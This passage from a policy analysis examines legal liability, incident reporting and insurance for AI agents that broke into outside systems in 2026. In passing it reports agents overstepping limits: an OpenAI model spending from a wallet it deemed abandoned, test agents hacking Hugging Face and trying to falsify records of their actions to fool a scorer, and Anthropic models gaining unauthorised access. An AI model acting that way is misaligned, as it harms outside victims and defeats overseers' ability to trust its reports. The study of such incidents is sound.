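Now take someone who thinks it equally likely that there have been 10 intrusions or 100, and who then learns that no court has ruled on any. If each intrusion has the same independent chance, the probability of no rulings after *n* intrusions is

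(1 − 0.006)ⁿ

This gives a 94% chance of no rulings if there were 10 intrusions and a 55% chance if there were 100. Learning that there were no rulings should therefore raise this person's confidence in the lower number only from 50% to about 63%.

Even this overstates what anyone could conclude in December 2026, because the calculation assumes that the courts have had time to rule. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack less than five months earlier, so there might well have been no ruling even if there had been a thousand intrusions.

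It can be hard for victims to find out who harmed them. On 26 June an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it without permission, reasoning that its funds were "effectively abandoned". Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered this in September. Until then, a wallet owner who noticed the missing money would have had little chance of finding out who took it.

Trends in the number of cases are unreliable as a measure of harm too. If better monitoring raised detection from 40 intrusions to 80 and nothing else changed, rulings would double even though agents were doing no more harm. Cases that reach court are also unrepresentative, since victims are more likely to sue over large losses than small ones. Judges might never see a type of intrusion that costs thousands of companies $20,000 each.

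None of this shows that the hidden harm is large. Most of the missing intrusions could be trivial, like many of those that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

### Does the fear of lawsuits suppress evidence?

Lawsuits can discourage companies from creating the records a court would need. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied this in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) by interviewing more than sixty people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers.

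Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and related rules protect much of the work done to prepare for litigation. So after a breach, companies often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, limited their direct contact with the client and restricted who inside the company could see their findings. Lawyers also often refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing.

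Court rulings have encouraged this caution. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Companies can avoid such an order by not having the findings put in writing.

The interviews are good evidence of how these lawyers and investigators work, but they cannot show how often the practice left a company less secure. They were also about companies that had suffered a breach, not developers whose agents had caused one. A developer has even more reason to be careful, because it is the likely defendant.

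OpenAI's response was similar in some ways. Its outside lawyers helped to manage it, and OpenAI describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". According to a Reuters report quoted by Slashdot, two people familiar with the company's wider investigation described it as locked down and shaped by lawyers. OpenAI still published its report, and LASST then used the report against the company. Lawyers for another developer could reasonably conclude that their client should publish less.

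This problem is serious but limited, because privilege covers advice and analysis, not the underlying facts. The developer's systems record an agent's traces automatically, so a court could order the developer to produce them no matter who ran the investigation. Courts can also punish a company that destroys such records.

Experience in hospitals is also more encouraging. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people responsible for managing risk and patient safety. She found that hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of lawsuits, and that many used information from lawsuits to improve care. This may be partly because many states protect hospitals' internal safety reviews from discovery.

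Air crash investigations offer a possible model. In the US, nobody may use the safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages, but the board publishes them, and victims can still sue and gather their own evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones. Developers might accept this more readily if the law also kept the researchers' conclusions out of suits for damages.

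### Can incident databases and reporting laws fill the gap?

Public databases mostly collect already published information. The AI Incident Database groups press articles about the 2026 intrusions, and the OECD runs a similar monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) counts three hacked organisations, the same number that Anthropic had disclosed in July. Such databases help researchers find cases, but they cannot show how common intrusions are because they miss incidents that developers keep secret.

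Reporting laws could cover undisclosed incidents, but Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to a developer's internal use of its models. The three main laws differ on whether they cover internal use.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
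| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Internal testing | Covered, but only for very serious incidents | Covered, with similar limits | Doubtful for a model that the developer never releases |
| Publication | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports by a state office | No general duty to publish |

California's SB 53 requires developers to file a report if they lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. Neither happened at Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

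That last rule might cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not to escape its staff's control, and that the attack did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The public might never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts individual reports from California's public records law. New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, so it is similarly unclear whether that act would cover the attack.

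The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in that it includes serious harm to property. However, the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reports that Europe's reporting rules may therefore not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The rules are more likely to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, but researchers attribute only about 5% of the agents to that model.

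US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The bill would make the largest AI companies report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Klonick.

A reporting duty also depends on the developer's own monitoring. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose most of the 19 incidents on its list. A developer that rarely checks its records would have little to report, so regulators would also need the power to inspect those records.

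## Would more private claims make developers more careful?

More private claims would probably make developers somewhat more careful about cheap precautions, such as checking that a hacking test has no route to the internet. The effect would be small as long as few victims claim and their losses are modest. Claims would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage.

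### The deterrence argument

Economists argue that if a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* applies this to crimes that models help people commit, and predicts that liable companies would "work quite hard" to prevent them. In a poll by the same magazine, 79% of respondents thought companies should definitely or probably be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm.

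The argument assumes that a developer expects to pay for victims' losses. In the earlier example of a hacking test, complete isolation cost $200,000 and avoided $500,000 in expected losses to outsiders. A developer that had to cover all those losses would pay for isolation. If victims claimed after only 2 of every 100 intrusions, isolation would save the developer $10,000, so the developer would have no financial reason to pay for it.

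Legal uncertainty can make people more careful or less, as the economists Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986. A developer that doesn't know how much care a jury will demand may take extra care to be safe. But for AI intrusions, much of the doubt is about whether the law compensates this kind of loss at all. Taking more care doesn't change whether it does, so this doubt only makes claims less threatening.

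A developer must also know which precautions work. Companies opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, complained that nobody agreed on what counted as responsible behaviour. The Argument describes the pressure to agree on a standard as a benefit of liability. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. The intrusions of 2026 mostly support his view, since developers already know how to check an internet connection and read their own logs. Liability is less useful for problems nobody knows how to solve, such as training a model never to stray from its task.

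The AI researcher Andrew Ng objects that an AI model is like an electric motor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it. That is a reasonable worry about criminals' misuse, but it does not apply to OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI was running the model itself.

Finally, the sums must be large enough to matter to the developer. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). At that rate, it took in $300,000, the amount of the earlier repair bill, about every five minutes. A lawsuit also brings legal fees and bad publicity and takes up managers' time, and these may matter more to the developer than the award.

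### Could courts or legislatures raise the stakes?

One answer to the shortage of claims is to make each successful claim more expensive. In a 1998 article on punitive damages, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed that the total award should be

D = H / q

where H is the harm and q is the chance that the defendant has to pay for it. If a developer pays for only 1 intrusion in 50, a $300,000 loss should lead to an award of $15 million.

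American courts would rarely allow this. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, which would limit the total here to about $3 million. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include conscious disregard for other people's safety but not ordinary carelessness.

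Private claims work less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes wider use of punitive damages for risks too large to insure, including after a "near miss", a small accident that could have been a disaster. The developer would then pay for the danger it had created even though no disaster had happened yet.

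Suppose each run of a badly isolated test has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an ordinary break-in and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer has only $100 billion, so it could not compensate victims of the catastrophe for the other $900 billion. That unpaid harm averages $9 million per run. To make the developer bear it, courts would have to add $90 million to the award for each ordinary break-in.

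The weak point is the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the real chance were 1 in 10 million, the extra award should be $900,000, and no court has a reliable way to choose between the two estimates. It is also uncertain whether the Constitution allows such an award. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly all the victims of a catastrophe.

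Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available. Weil and colleagues compare it to the insurance drivers must carry, but nuclear power is a closer model for very large losses. American law requires the owner of a nuclear plant to carry $500 million of insurance, makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more, and caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to watch the others, but a cap would leave taxpayers and victims to bear any losses above it.

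### Has liability changed conduct elsewhere?

Data breaches are the closest comparison, and the evidence from them is not very encouraging. In a 2016 study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky found that the typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. He concluded that companies had little financial reason to spend much more on security.

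An earlier study by Romanosky, David Hoffman and Alessandro Acquisti covered about 230 federal lawsuits over data breaches between 2000 and 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and about six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. So a company could apparently reduce its legal risk by helping customers after a breach, even if it had done nothing to prevent the breach. The study did not measure whether the lawsuits improved security.

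Publicity may have had more effect. Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Acquisti compared US states before and after they required companies to disclose breaches, using data from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. If that result carries over to AI, secret settlements could weaken deterrence even when developers pay victims in full.

Research on pollution gives stronger evidence that liability itself affects how careful companies are. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries affected by the ruling with others. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. But these companies faced a well-known type of claim for large sums, which AI developers do not yet face.

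Liability can change how doctors behave, but studies disagree on whether it makes patients safer. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over treatment in military hospitals but their families could. Doctors provided about 5% less inpatient care to patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that after five states limited malpractice awards between 2003 and 2005, hospital safety there gradually declined compared with other states.

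The evidence on compulsory insurance is mixed too. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, using US data from 1970 to 1998, found that more car insurance led to more road deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Judson Boomhower found that after Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds against clean-up costs, small producers' environmental record improved, while most large producers' hardly changed. Compulsory insurance might therefore improve conduct more at small testing firms than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

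### How insurance passes the cost on

An insurer that has to pay claims against a developer has its own reason to care how the developer runs its tests. Suppose it expects claims of $500,000 a year from a developer with weak isolation and $100,000 from one with good isolation, and adds 30% for costs and profit. It would charge them $650,000 and $130,000 a year, so if the first developer could get good isolation by spending $200,000, its premium would fall by $520,000 a year.

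But insurance can only pass on liability that exists. If just 2 in 100 victims claimed, the difference in premiums would shrink to $10,400. California also does not let insurance cover punitive damages, so insurers could not price them there.

Insurers can set conditions as well as prices. Companies applying for cyber insurance fill in long questionnaires about their safeguards and pay less if their security is good, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. For AI, an insurer could require an independent check of every test environment, but the insurer would need people who understand such environments and some record of past losses.

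That record is thin. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which the businesses that deploy AI barely appeared. An insurer cannot learn from such data how often test agents escape or what a break-in costs.

Some insurers are responding by excluding AI. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies has been available since January (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). Other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,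 Marsh CEO Says*).

Specialist start-ups are trying to fill the gap. Trout, writing for LawAI, names four that help insurers price AI risk or provide dedicated cover: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Trout works for AIUC.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that companies will adopt AI more slowly because insurers are reluctant to cover it. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* presents the same reluctance as an incentive for the industry to develop clearer safety standards. That incentive is strongest for companies that need insurance. A rich developer can pay ordinary claims itself, without an insurer inspecting its tests. If a small customer's agent breaks into a rival's systems, the customer may have neither insurance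 nor money, leaving the rival to pursue the developer.

### What has Anthropic told investors?

In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic also warned that customers and users may sue over harm caused by its agents, which can delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic does not know whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. It said the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Even if they are enforceable, they would not bind a hacking victim who has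 no contract with the company.

Anthropic said that individual insurers, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It has promised to cover some losses without an upper limit, and its insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

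These warnings are weak evidence that the threat of claims has made Anthropic more careful. In a prospectus, companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding one. But shareholders will now have a reason to ask what an intrusion could cost, and Anthropic would find it harder to treat a large claim as a minor expense.

### Are regulators better placed?

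In a 1984 article, Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and badly when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to AI developers, so his theory supports using both liability and regulation.

| | Private claims | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Only after harm, and often years later | Can stop a dangerous test in advance, but rules take years to write |
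| Expertise | Generalist judges and juries, with experts hired by each side | Specialist staff who can compare many incidents, if the agency can recruit them |
| Compensation | Goes to the victim | Fines usually go to the state |
| Political independence | The victim needs no official's approval | Depends on who runs the agency |

Regulation is better than private claims at preventing a disaster, but worse at paying for repairs. The strongest reason not to rely on regulators alone is that they may not be politically independent. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. Nolan reports that a federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, although an appeals court upheld the company's designation as a security risk in September. A government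 in conflict with one developer may find it hard to regulate that developer and its rivals fairly.

Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has sued several AI companies, told Axios that there was "complete political gridlock in Washington" and that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general". But he profits from such cases, and few claims over the break-ins so far would pay enough to interest a lawyer like him.

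Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, seems sympathetic to holding someone responsible. In September he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to Free Press Journal. He also asked whether an innocent user should pay for a result that nobody could foresee.

### What might Congress change?

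Apart from claims under the CFAA, most of a victim's claims would come from state law, which Congress can override. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies, while forty state attorneys general objected that the ban would leave people unprotected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

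That ban had an exception for laws that apply to everyone, so Hugging Face could probably still have sued for negligence. The ban would have been more likely to block California's AB 316, because that law applies only to AI.

The Trump administration has kept trying to block state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, while keeping general laws such as those on fraud and consumer protection. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. If "penalising" included awards of damages, a company attacked by a criminal could lose its already weak claim against the developer. Victims of a developer's own tests would be largely unaffected.

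In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower limit that would rarely apply to break-ins. Her RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI, if the developers publish information about how their models work.

Other members of Congress want more liability. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim, and Hawley and Murphy's bill would make developers liable for reckless design. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, released in March 2026, would give developers a federal duty of care but override some state AI laws.

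Congress is also divided over child safety online. A Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care when designing features that keep children engaged, but the House left that requirement out of the KIDS Act it passed, according to Axios. Even the Senate bill would not help a company whose computers an AI agent hacked, because it protects a platform's young users.
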